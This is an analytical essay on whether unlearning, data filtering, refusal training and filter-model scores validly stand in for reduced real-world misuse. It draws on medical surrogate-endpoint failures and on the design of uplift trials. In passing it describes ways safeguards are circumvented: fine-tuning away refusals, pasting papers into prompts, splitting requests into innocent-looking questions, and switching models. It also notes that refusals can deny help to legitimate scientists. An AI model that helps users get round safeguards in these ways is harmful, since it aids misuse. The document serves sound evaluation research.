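# Validating Unlearning and Refusal Metrics as Evidence of Reduced Misuse

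## Capability removal, the scores that report it, and what they stand for

Capability removal is any change a developer makes so that an AI model cannot, or will not, help with a dangerous task such as growing a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. Developers report how well the change worked with a test score, such as the share of hazardous biology questions the model still gets right or the share of harmful requests it declines. Many of them conclude from a better score that people who mean harm now get less help from the model. That may be true, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

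A 2025 project on biology knowledge shows how a low test score comes to be treated as evidence of reduced risk. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, varying only the training data. They trained one model on the full dataset and the others on data filtered to remove documents close to the biology of weapons. The researchers, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, then gave the models WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that borders on weapons work. Guessing earns 25 per cent, and the unfiltered model scored about 50. EleutherAI's blog post announcing the work, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, describes the best filtered models' performance as "near-random chance" and argues that a model without dangerous knowledge is unlikely to be helpful even after someone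 removes its refusals. University of Oxford (2025) made a stronger claim in its announcement, that the method "reduces risk without sacrificing openness". The paper is more cautious. It reports chance-level results only on a version of the test in which the model cannot compare the answer options, and it states that the test does not directly evaluate a model's biorisk capabilities. Nobody in the experiments tried to use the models for any task, harmful or otherwise.

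### How developers remove a capability

In unlearning, a developer trains a finished model further on "forget" texts, which cover the unwanted subject, and "retain" texts, which cover everything worth keeping. The training aims to disrupt how the model processes the forget texts without changing how it handles the retain texts. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues used for comparison, alters the model's activations, the numbers it computes between question and answer, until those produced by harmful text no longer resemble the originals. A related technique redirects the activations while the model runs, with no extra training. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that this lowered one model's score on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 43.10 to 26.47 per cent, while its score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell only from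 58.90 to 58.05. Reports on unlearning usually give both kinds of score, because a developer could also bring the first down to 25 per cent, the level of random guessing, by damaging the model's general abilities.

Data filtering takes place before the model has learned anything. O'Brien and colleagues listed terms typical of the unwanted biology and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. In their stricter version, they removed all flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the main training text. In the milder version, they used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the training data for one of its open-weight models (models whose files are published, so that anyone can run and alter them) for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).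 The makers of the biological models Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out certain viral data (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026). The newest commercial case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 81.0 per cent on the company's internal hacking test, against 90.5 for a similar version without the risk-reduction measures (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights at all. AISI's own tests on protein models found the method effective and selective, but not necessarily durable once someone trains the model further.

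Refusal training changes how a model responds to harmful requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. The developer shows the finished model many harmful and harmless requests and rewards it for declining the harmful ones, often using a written set of rules as the standard. The usual score is the share of a fixed list of harmful requests that the model refuses, or the share of attempts that succeed. Because the knowledge remains, further training can bring it back into use. Thinking Machines trained a variant of its own open-weight model, Inkling, to comply with harmful requests in order to see what the model could do without its refusals. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* concludes that refusals cannot count as a durable safeguard once the weights are public.

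A filter model is a separate program that stands between the user and the main model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the common arrangement. One classifier reads each request and blocks it if it looks harmful, and another reads the request and the draft answer together and can block the answer. Both log what they stop, so the developer can ban repeat offenders. This arrangement depends on the developer running the model on its own servers, and the developer can also switch the filters off. OpenAI did this for testers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, whose *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* assesses a model released to selected organisations in June 2026. With the filters off, the testers found the model highly capable. An ordinary user, with the filters on, might get far less from the same model, so a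 score means little unless the reader knows which configuration produced it.

### Uplift, surrogates and the chain from safeguard to harm

The public cares about misuse uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when they add a model to the tools they already have. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how this changes the evaluator's question from whether a model ever emits dangerous content to whether it meaningfully increases the harmful actions that users can perform. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in 100 people can complete a laboratory task with textbooks and a search engine, and 18 in 100 can when they also have a model. The uplift is 8 in 100. If 15 in 100 could complete it with a version from which the developer has removed the capability, the removal effect, which is the part of the uplift that the safeguard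 takes away, is 3 in 100. A test score that drops to the level of guessing is compatible with a removal effect of 8, 3 or 0 in 100.

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome one cares about. A doctor who prescribes a statin to prevent a heart attack checks the patient's cholesterol a few weeks later to see whether the drug is working, because the heart attack may be twenty years away or may never happen. Cholesterol has proved a good surrogate for statins, but some other drugs have improved a surrogate without helping patients, or have even killed some of them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies to AI the medical rule that a proxy supports a claim about the real endpoint only if it predicts that endpoint in the population concerned. Unlearning and refusal scores are proxies for how often people with harmful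 aims would succeed.

Six links lie between the developer's decision and the harm.

| Link | What happens there |
|---|---|
| 1. Safeguard | The developer unlearns, filters data, trains refusals or adds a filter model |
| 2. Score | The model answers fewer test questions correctly, or declines more test requests |
| 3. Help received | A user with a harmful aim comes away with less, even after rephrasing, pasting in documents or trying another model |
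| 4. Success | That user becomes less likely to complete the task |
| 5. Attempts | Fewer people try, or they give up sooner |
| 6. Harm | Fewer people suffer injury or loss |

Unlearning and refusal scores belong to link 2, but the claims that developers and researchers attach to them concern later links. EleutherAI's remark that an ignorant model is unlikely to help concerns link 3, and Oxford's "reduces risk" concerns link 6. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the hazardous-knowledge test, is subtitled "Measuring and Reducing Malicious Use With Unlearning", and malicious use belongs at link 5 or later. This habit extends beyond unlearning. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) complain that the field conflates metrics such as refusal rates with real-world outcomes, and they note that halving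 a toxicity score need not halve the harm.

Each step in the chain can fail for its own reasons. A low score may not mean that a model gives users little help, because users can supply information that the test questions leave out. When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract containing the answer into the prompt, their filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. They note, fairly, that a person who can find the right paper could read it unaided, so the model may add little. This seems right for looking up a fact, but less clearly right for someone who has the paper and cannot follow it. Even with a model's help, a person needs materials, practice and manual skill to succeed. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, end as soon as the output appears, so they do not show whether anyone could have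 acted on it.

Attempts at misuse are even harder to observe. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that "could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). Such a block is evidence that worrying use occurs, but it does not show whether the people blocked gave up or switched to another model, which is the problem of substitution.

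Clymer and colleagues have tried to calculate expected harm from test results. They define expected harm as the number of attempts in a year, times the average chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. They model the safeguard as a delay. Suppose an unprotected model lets a novice make ten useful requests in one day, and getting those ten past the safeguards takes five days more. On day six, the novice has the chance of success that the unprotected model would have given on day one. Some novices will have quit by then, which lowers the risk. Getting from a test result to a risk this way requires substantial assumptions. The calculation holds the number of attempts per year fixed and lets the AI model affect risk only through the time an attempt takes. The researchers say that some of their assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious values, and they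 call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A Google DeepMind paper of the same year, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), states that red teaming can quantify how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

### Why developers use proxies anyway

It would be unfair to blame developers for measuring at link 2, because the later links are so hard to observe. Serious harm is rare, so estimating its rate takes many observations. Kaur calculates how well a clean result on 520 test prompts distinguishes a model that produces harm once in 1,000 prompts from one that does so once in 2,000. The clean result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it barely favors the lower rate. Real catastrophes are far rarer than one in 1,000 of anything a developer could count, and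 an attack may take months or years to prepare. Researchers also cannot ethically recruit people to build a weapon and see who succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous one, so even a trial with people relies on a proxy, though one much further along the chain.

Laboratory trials are also expensive and slow. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts the cost of developing a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, against millions for a laboratory trial large enough to detect an effect. It expects that researchers might manage such trials once a year, but new models arrive more often than that. SecureBio had pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol was with its first outside users before the end of June. A trial begun on GPT-5.5 could easily have produced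 its results after that model was superseded. Thinking Machines calls safety testing an "imperfect but essential proxy" for real-world capability, which is reasonable as long as somebody measures how imperfect it is. SecureBio concedes that the link between test performance and potential for harm is poorly understood. It proposes running a few good trials and looking for "correlates of uplift", cheap scores that move with the trial results and can stand in for them between trials.

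### Measuring well and predicting well

Whether a score measures what it is named for is a separate question from whether a change in it predicts a change in misuse. Papers on unlearning mostly address the first question, and sometimes treat it as settled. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes accuracy on the WMDP questions as reflecting "whether the model has truly forgotten" the sensitive knowledge, and *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) interprets lower accuracy as more successful forgetting.

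*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) judged that 20 of the 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions it reviewed did not test dangerous knowledge. It estimates that a model that had lost only the dangerous facts should still score about 30 per cent, so a model that scores 25 has probably lost some harmless knowledge too. The WMDP paper withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish, and found that two models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for more hazardous ones, but it only compares scores on two sets of questions and does not involve users or the tasks they might attempt.

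To tell whether a change in score predicts a change in how often people succeed at a harmful task, researchers need to measure both changes for a number of safeguards. If novices fail because they keep contaminating their cell cultures, unlearning could lower a model's score on a flawless test of virology facts from 50 to 25 per cent without changing the novices' success rate. Conversely, scores on a sloppy test that includes harmless questions might still fall furthest for the safeguards that deprive users of the most help.

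Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, drew the same distinction for commercial products. Companies usually validate an automatic test by checking that it agrees with human judges or ranks models as people would. Neither check shows whether a change that improves the test result will also improve what customers do. Schultzberg looked at 183 past experiments from the archive of the website Upworthy, with precise measurements of both the test result and the audience's response, and found only a weak relationship between them. A test result can therefore be a poor predictor even when both quantities are measured precisely, but these experiments changed web content, so they don't establish how often this happens with bioweapons safeguards. Schultzberg also devised a rule for deciding which changes a company could safely launch or drop on the test result alone. Under that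 rule, all 183 would have needed a live experiment.

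## How surrogate endpoints failed in medicine

Medical researchers have often measured a surrogate and the outcome it stands for in the same patients, so drug trials offer a good record of how the two can diverge. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20 to 78 per cent of trials use a surrogate as the main outcome, depending on the disease and on what counts as a surrogate. Such trials are shorter, smaller and cheaper. The four treatments described here all improved a surrogate in randomised trials, and the reasons for expecting this to benefit patients still sound good. However, none showed the expected benefit, and two raised the death rate.

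### Encainide and flecainide: fewer extra heartbeats, more deaths

A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats that start in the ventricles, its main pumping chambers. Survivors who have these beats die suddenly more often than those who don't. Doctors had a plausible explanation, which was that an extra beat can set off ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that pumps no blood. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, quotes an estimate from large population studies that linked 25 to 50 per cent of sudden cardiac deaths to irregular rhythms. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, hospitals began to monitor and treat extra beats in the late 1960s and did so for two decades without trial evidence. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats well. Pratt and Moye (1990)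 later noted in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that data on more than 3,000 earlier patients had shown no sign of serious danger.

Even Bernard Lown, a cardiologist who promoted the theory, thought that only a minority of patients needed their extra beats suppressed. Leefmann also recounts Bennett Holman's history of a conference that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and drug companies organised on whether approval trials had to count deaths or could count extra beats. Companies backed the cardiologist who set the agenda, and most speakers favoured counting beats. The FDA agreed, though several of its staff acknowledged that suppressing beats did not guarantee a benefit. Leefmann accepts Holman's account for the sake of argument, without testing it. If Holman's account is right, the theory was reasonable but the profession's confidence in it was partly manufactured.

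The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987. Its investigators recruited 2,309 people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. They first tried the study drugs on each patient, then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug suppressed to either that drug or a placebo. Every patient assigned to a drug had therefore already shown the desired improvement in the surrogate.

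After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 per cent). The investigators stopped that part of the trial and published these figures in their *Preliminary report* (1989). A later count reached 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Irregular rhythms killed 43 of the patients on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo, so the drugs had increased the kind of death that doctors prescribed them to prevent. Events that patients survived, such as fainting, heart failure and new heart attacks, were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor who saw only the survivors would have seen no sign of the harm.

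### Torcetrapib: better cholesterol, more deaths

People with low HDL cholesterol, the "good" kind, have more heart attacks, even when a statin has already lowered their LDL, the harmful kind. NEJM Clinician, which summarises trials for doctors, described the resulting theory that raising HDL in these patients should prevent heart attacks. Lipids also had a decent record as a surrogate by then. The statistician Thomas Fleming reviewed that record in a talk published in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). Across 50 trials of early treatments, lowering LDL by 10 per cent had not improved overall survival, but statins, which lowered it by about 30 per cent, did help patients live longer. The drug torcetrapib was expected to both raise HDL and lower LDL.

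The manufacturer sponsored a trial of 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. All took the statin atorvastatin, and about half, chosen at random, also took torcetrapib. At twelve months, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72.1 per cent and LDL had fallen by 24.9 per cent. The trial was meant to follow patients for an average of four and a half years, but NEJM Clinician reported that it ended after a median of 550 days. The death rate was 58 per cent higher in the torcetrapib group than in the other group (95 per cent confidence interval, 14 to 119 per cent), and the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25 per cent higher.

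Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mmHg and disturbed the balance of salts in the blood. These side effects may explain the deaths, but the investigators could not rule out that the harm came from blocking the drug's intended target, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood.

Fleming used the case to warn against "bridging", which means trusting a surrogate for one treatment because it worked for another that acts differently. Lipid levels had become a trusted surrogate because of statins, which act differently from torcetrapib. AI developers do the same if they treat a low WMDP score as equally good evidence whether it comes from data filtering, unlearning or redirected activations. A low score might predict less help for users after one of these methods but not after another.

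### Sodium fluoride: denser bones, no fewer fractures

Osteoporosis thins the bones until they break easily. Most treatments in the 1980s slowed the loss of bone, whereas fluoride could make the body build more. Lindsay (1990), in *Fluoride and Bone*, an editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, recalls the "great hope" that doctors placed in it. The hope was reasonable because people with denser bones suffer fewer fractures. But there were also early reasons for doubt, since fluoride enters the mineral crystals of bone and changes their size and structure, and the new bone can be disorganised. Hardly any well-controlled studies had counted fractures, so in the early 1980s the US National Institutes of Health invited researchers to run such studies.

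*Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*, by Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues, looks back on their own trial, the best known of these. For four years, they gave 202 women with osteoporosis calcium and either 75 milligrams of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo. In the fluoride group, bone density rose by 35 per cent in the lower spine and 12 per cent in the neck of the thigh bone, but fell by 4 per cent in the shaft of the forearm. The fluoride group had 163 new spinal fractures and the placebo group had 136, a difference that chance could explain. The fluoride group also had 72 new fractures elsewhere in the skeleton, compared with 24 in the placebo group, which chance could not easily explain.

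The trial had weaknesses. Only 135 of the 202 women completed it, and Lindsay notes that most of the extra fractures outside the spine were incomplete. But complete fractures were also twice as common among the women on fluoride, and a smaller trial in Detroit gave similar results. Haguenauer, Shea and colleagues (2000) reviewed the trials in *Fluoride for treating postmenopausal osteoporosis* and concluded that fluoride raised bone density in the spine without preventing fractures there, and that higher doses caused more fractures elsewhere.

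Lindsay's editorial endorses bone density as a way to find the women most likely to break a bone, but rejects a rise in density under fluoride as evidence that fractures will fall. Both positions are right, because density predicts fractures in untreated women, but fluoride also changes the bone in other ways, so the relationship no longer holds for women who take it. The same could happen with hazardous-knowledge scores. They might correctly rank ordinary models by how much those models help a novice and still mislead about a model that someone has altered to lower its score.

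### Bevacizumab: slower tumours, no proven gain in survival

Tumours need new blood vessels to grow, and bevacizumab (sold as Avastin) blocks a protein that stimulates them. *Paclitaxel plus Bevacizumab versus Paclitaxel Alone for Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Miller, Wang and colleagues, 2007) reported a trial of the drug in 722 patients whose breast cancer had spread. All received the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel, and about half also received bevacizumab. The main outcome was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Adding bevacizumab doubled the median from 5.9 months to 11.8. Median overall survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 25.2 without it, a difference well within the range of chance. Holding the cancer back for six months would have been expected to lengthen life, because the advancing cancer caused nearly nine in ten of the deaths in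 the trial.

The FDA's outside advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval, but the agency approved the drug in February 2008 on condition that its maker, Genentech, confirm the benefit in two further trials. Pazdur (2010), in *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication*, describes what followed. In AVADO, which had 736 patients according to NEJM Clinician, a higher dose of bevacizumab delayed progression by 0.9 months. In RIBBON1, the other trial, the delay was 1.2 or 2.9 months, depending on the chemotherapy. None of the four breast cancer trials the FDA had by then showed a significant gain in survival, and between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent of the patients in those trials died from the drug's effects. In December 2010 the FDA's Office of New Drugs recommended withdrawing the approval for breast cancer.

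This failure was milder than the others. The survival data from the first trial are compatible with anything from a 28 per cent lower death rate to a 5 per cent higher one, so bevacizumab may extend some lives a little. More patients were alive after one year with it (81.2 per cent against 73.4). The surrogate mainly exaggerated the benefit. Pazdur suspected that the first trial's result was a "random high", because the FDA relied on an interim analysis of 65 per cent of the planned events. That can't be the whole explanation, since the final analysis by Miller and colleagues, with 624 events, still showed a gap of about six months on the surrogate. The effect on the surrogate shrank when others tried to repeat it, and the smaller effect brought no measurable gain in survival.

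### Four ways for a surrogate to fail

In 1996 Fleming and David DeMets published a classification of the reasons surrogates fail, based on where the surrogate and the treatment lie on the causal paths to the outcome. Fleming explained the classification with examples in his talk to the Institute of Medicine.

A surrogate may not be part of what causes the outcome. Among pregnant women with HIV, those with fewer CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, pass the virus to their babies more often. Raising the mother's CD4 count with a drug late in pregnancy has no effect on transmission, because the count plays no part in how the virus reaches the child. A hazardous-knowledge score would fail in the same way if more capable models answered more of the questions correctly and gave better laboratory advice, but neither ability depended on the other. Unlearning the answers would then lower the score without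 making the advice worse.

Sometimes a surrogate tracks only one of the several ways a disease can develop. Patients who carry a certain antibiotic-resistant bacterium in the gut are at risk of a bloodstream infection, and researchers wanted to treat clearing the bacterium from the gut as evidence that a treatment protected patients. Fleming objected that the bacteria may also live on the skin, where a gut test will not find them. Similarly, a model can refuse every openly harmful request on a test list while its users get the same help through a series of innocent-looking questions or from a different model.

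A surrogate can also miss a real benefit when a treatment works in a way the surrogate does not measure. Children with chronic granulomatous disease have weak immune defences that leave them open to serious infections. Researchers testing gamma-interferon as a treatment considered measuring only how well the children's cells killed bacteria, because they did not want to give half the children three placebo injections a week. They decided to measure clinical outcomes as well. The drug reduced bad outcomes by 70 per cent but had no effect on bacterial killing, so the surrogate alone would have led them to abandon a good treatment. Similarly, a developer who bans repeat offenders might prevent a fair amount of misuse without changing the model's refusal rate on a fixed list of requests.

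Finally, a treatment can do harm that the surrogate does not measure. Patients with kidney failure often have too few red blood cells, and those with more die less often. One trial compared a standard dose of the drug Epogen with a high dose. In both groups, each ten-point rise in hematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells, was associated with a 30 per cent lower risk of death. The high dose raised hematocrit by nearly ten points more than the standard dose, so one would have expected at least 25 per cent fewer deaths. Deaths were instead 30 per cent higher in the high-dose group, probably in part because the drug promoted blood clots. A refusal could similarly do unmeasured harm by sending a would-be attacker from a service that logs and bans misuse to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. It could also deny help to vaccine scientists.

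Fleming counts encainide, flecainide and torcetrapib as cases of unmeasured harm. Fluoride probably belongs with them, although another possible explanation is that bone strength depends on more than density. Bevacizumab is harder to classify, because tumour growth surely lies on the causal path to death from cancer, and the main problem may have been that the drug had only a small effect on that growth.

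### Surrogates that earned trust

Fleming called validated surrogates "relatively rare" and named two. The first is blood pressure, which stands in for the clinical harms that blood pressure drugs aim to prevent. Across many trials of several drug classes, the size of the fall in blood pressure predicted the size of the benefit. The validation covers only the types of drug and the outcomes in those trials, not everything that lowers blood pressure. It also does not cover reductions of every size, since Fleming lists very large ones among the cases where a larger effect was not better.

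The other is the return of colon cancer after surgery. About half of patients whose lymph nodes contain cancer at the time of the operation have a recurrence and die within five years, so doctors give them chemotherapy to destroy any cancer the surgeon could not see. An analysis of 18 randomised trials showed that treatments which delayed or reduced recurrence improved survival in proportion. Fleming was not very excited by this success, because recurrence comes so close to death in this disease that measuring it instead of survival saves little time. He remarked that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least". If the same holds for AI, a novice's success at a harmless laboratory task should be a better guide to misuse than a multiple-choice score, but it is also far more expensive to measure.

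In HIV, a surrogate may be valid for only some patients. In 2011 Fleming thought that a treatment that kept the virus undetectable for a year would "probably" prevent AIDS illnesses and deaths in patients who were already very ill, with CD4 counts below 150. He considered the question much more complicated for people with a recent infection, for whom a surrogate would be more useful because their illness may be many years away.

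For blood pressure and colon cancer recurrence, researchers measured both the surrogate and the real outcome in many trials, and found that the size of the effect on the surrogate predicted the size of the effect on the outcome. Few surrogates have been tested this way. Fleming judged that most biological markers are at best "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit and that many merely correlate with one. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision-making*, list more than thirty statistical methods for evaluating a surrogate, the earliest from 1989, yet they still had to recommend that regulators and health-care payers prioritize formal evaluation. Patients may hear little about this. Manyara and colleagues could not find a published trial report that showed good practice in telling participants that the trial used a surrogate, so they adapted an example from a trial protocol.

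### Where the comparison with medicine weakens

Validating a surrogate endpoint requires comparing many treatments. AI researchers can easily collect the scores for this comparison, because they can copy a model, apply a different safeguard to each copy and put the same thousand questions to all of them, which no doctor can do with a patient. The outcome is much harder to measure. The CAST investigators counted 78 deaths over an average of ten months, but nobody can count the attacks that a safeguard prevented.

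Most patients also want their treatment to work, so they take the tablets and come back for the blood test. Someone who intends to misuse a model wants the safeguard to fail and may spend weeks looking for a way around it. A trial in which volunteers give up after an afternoon could therefore make a weak safeguard look strong.

The largest difference between medicine and AI misuse is that people who want to misuse a model can respond to what is published about its safeguards. High blood pressure damages arteries in the same way whether or not anyone has published a study of it. Bacteria and viruses evolve resistance to drugs, but without foresight. A person who learns from a developer's announcement that a model has never seen the literature on dangerous viruses can paste the papers into the prompt, train the model further on them or choose a competitor's product. A safeguard might therefore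 reduce the help that users get during a trial and stop doing so a few months later, even though neither the model nor its score has changed. Researchers would have to repeat the trial whenever attackers found a new method, possibly by reading the first trial, whereas doctors can still rely on blood-pressure trials from decades ago.

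## Stating the claim to be tested

Testing whether a safeguard reduces misuse requires comparing how often people succeed at a harmful task with and without it, just as a drug trial compares death rates with and without a treatment. Researchers have to decide beforehand which people and which task to test, and what other help those people will have.

### Uplift and the removal effect

Misuse uplift and the removal effect are both differences between two probabilities, for the same kind of person attempting the same task:

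*Uplift* = P(success with existing tools and the model) − P(success with existing tools)

*Removal effect* = P(success with the unmodified model) − P(success with the safeguarded model)

People keep their existing tools in both of the conditions that the removal effect compares. In the earlier example, the safeguard removed 3 of the 8 percentage points of uplift, leaving 5.

Clymer and colleagues calculate the remaining uplift in expected damage rather than in points, by subtracting the risk with no AI model from the risk with the safeguarded model. A developer needs that figure to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, but it doesn't show whether the safeguard had any effect. If the unmodified model never helped anyone, the remaining uplift and the removal effect are both zero.

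A pass or fail verdict also does not measure a removal effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon tested a pre-release model on plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. To cross the threshold in the main test, the model had to raise experts' ratings of the plans by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the rating scale, both for plans written from scratch and for plans revised with the model's help. The model crossed this threshold for radiological weapons. Amazon added safeguards, retested, and found that it no longer did. The verdict is useful for a release decision, but it would be the same whether the rise in ratings had shrunk from 11 to 9 per cent of the scale or vanished. A smaller second study would also find fewer significant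 differences, regardless of the safeguards' effect.

Even an exact removal effect covers only part of what people mean by misuse. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, note that AI can also raise the number of attempted attacks or the harm from each successful attack. If a safeguard cuts the success rate from 18 to 15 per cent while attempts rise by a fifth, the number of successful attacks stays the same. The claim should therefore be limited to success per attempt, which a trial can test.

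### Differences and ratios

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio, U, which divides performance with the model by performance without it. In the same example, 10 per cent of people succeeded unaided, 18 per cent with the unmodified model and 15 per cent with the safeguarded one, so U is 1.8 for the unmodified model and 1.5 for the safeguarded one. Because a ratio has no units, readers can compare studies that measured accuracy, speed or quality. Most people also understand a phrase like "five times better".

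The ratio doesn't show how common success was to begin with. A rise from 1 to 5 per cent and a rise from 15 to 75 per cent both give a U of 5, but in 1,000 attempts the first adds 40 successes and the second adds 600. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a U of 5 as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. If 30 per cent of people succeed unaided, U cannot exceed 3.3, even if the model makes every user succeed.

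When nobody succeeds unaided, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny, which makes sense if the task is impossible without the model. But a trial includes only a sample of people. Suppose none of 20 people succeed with the internet and one of 20 succeeds with a model. U is infinite, but a group of 20 would produce no successes about a third of the time even if the true unaided rate were 5 per cent. An infinite ratio also can't show how much a safeguard helps. If a safeguard cuts success from 40 per cent to 1 per cent and the unaided rate is zero, U is infinite both before and after, even though the removal effect is 39 percentage points.

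A developer can avoid most of this by publishing the success rate in every group, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they like. The claim is better stated in percentage points, because multiplying the percentage-point reduction by the number of attempts gives the number of successes prevented.

### Actor, task, tools and time

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies. Magic's policy describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and a million dollars' worth of computing. xAI's mentions only "terrorists", and three policies describe no attacker. Zhang proposes that developers specify six attributes before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

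Even "novice" has several meanings. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Amazon limited its biology group to people who had passed at least one college-level course in microbiology or a related life science but had not completed a degree in the field. Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone with less training because such a person could not act on the model's advice. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial whose participants had no background in science or technology, so most of them probably would not have qualified for Amazon's group. A safeguard could have a large effect on one of these two groups without affecting the other.

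The task needs a definite end point. In the Amazon and Reflection studies, participants produced a written plan, which experts graded. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers at Los Alamos National Laboratory to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. They counted an attempt as successful only if a mass spectrometer detected the product. A model might improve the plan without improving the laboratory work, so an effect on one end point is weak evidence of an effect on the other. The task also needs a definite starting point, because a model can be better at revising a plan than at helping someone write one, or the reverse.

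The difficulty of the task limits the effect a trial can measure. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that few or no participants can finish without the model, and they found their own task too easy. If 80 per cent succeed unaided, no model can raise that rate by more than 20 percentage points. But if nobody succeeds even with the unmodified model, the trial will measure a removal effect of zero for every safeguard. The best task is one that people rarely complete with existing tools but fairly often complete with the unmodified model.

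The choice of comparison tools can reverse the conclusion. Amazon's comparison group had an ordinary search engine. Reflection compared its open-weight model, Beam, with a rival model, Kimi K3, because it judges "marginal risk" against what comparable open-weight models already offer. Twenty novices had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, with only their assigned model to help. The mean score was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam, but 17 of the 20 scored zero, and one person earned about 85 per cent of the Kimi group's points. At most, this is slight evidence that Beam helps novices less than Kimi K3 does. Reflection also concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The many zero scores make that plausible for this task, but the trial had no group without a model, and nobody could combine a model with the internet, as a real novice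 would.

The time a trial allows matters most for safeguards that delay people without stopping them. Suppose a user's chance of success with the unmodified model grows by one percentage point a day, reaches 15 per cent on day 15 and then stays there. A safeguard that takes five days to get around would have a removal effect of 5 points in a ten-day trial and zero in a three-week trial. Clymer and colleagues average over an estimate of how long attackers are willing to spend, and count only efforts lasting more than two weeks as attempts. Amazon's longest session was six hours. The number of tries matters in the same way. The Los Alamos volunteers had two tries at the experiment, whereas a determined attacker could make many more.

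### Novices or experts

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* distinguishes two ways a model can contribute to misuse: it can help a beginner learn to handle dangerous biological materials, or it can make an expert's work easier. Most of the trials above recruited beginners, and people in the field disagree about whether that is the right choice.

Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out skilled people. First, they argue that experts can already plan an attack, so including them would mix existing ability with the model's contribution and inflate the result. This is a weak argument if the trial assigns experts to both groups at random, because their existing ability then raises the success rate in both groups and cancels out when they are compared. If many experts succeed unaided, including them would more likely shrink the measured uplift than inflate it. Their second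 reason is better: most safety policies are about whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat, and a trial with experts does not test that.

Novices also far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose a country has 1,000 untrained adults for every trained biologist, and the same fraction of each group would attempt an attack. Cutting the novices' success rate by 0.01 percentage points would prevent as many successful attacks as cutting the biologists' by 10 percentage points. Reducing the biologists' success rate would matter more if they made more attempts or did more damage when they succeeded.

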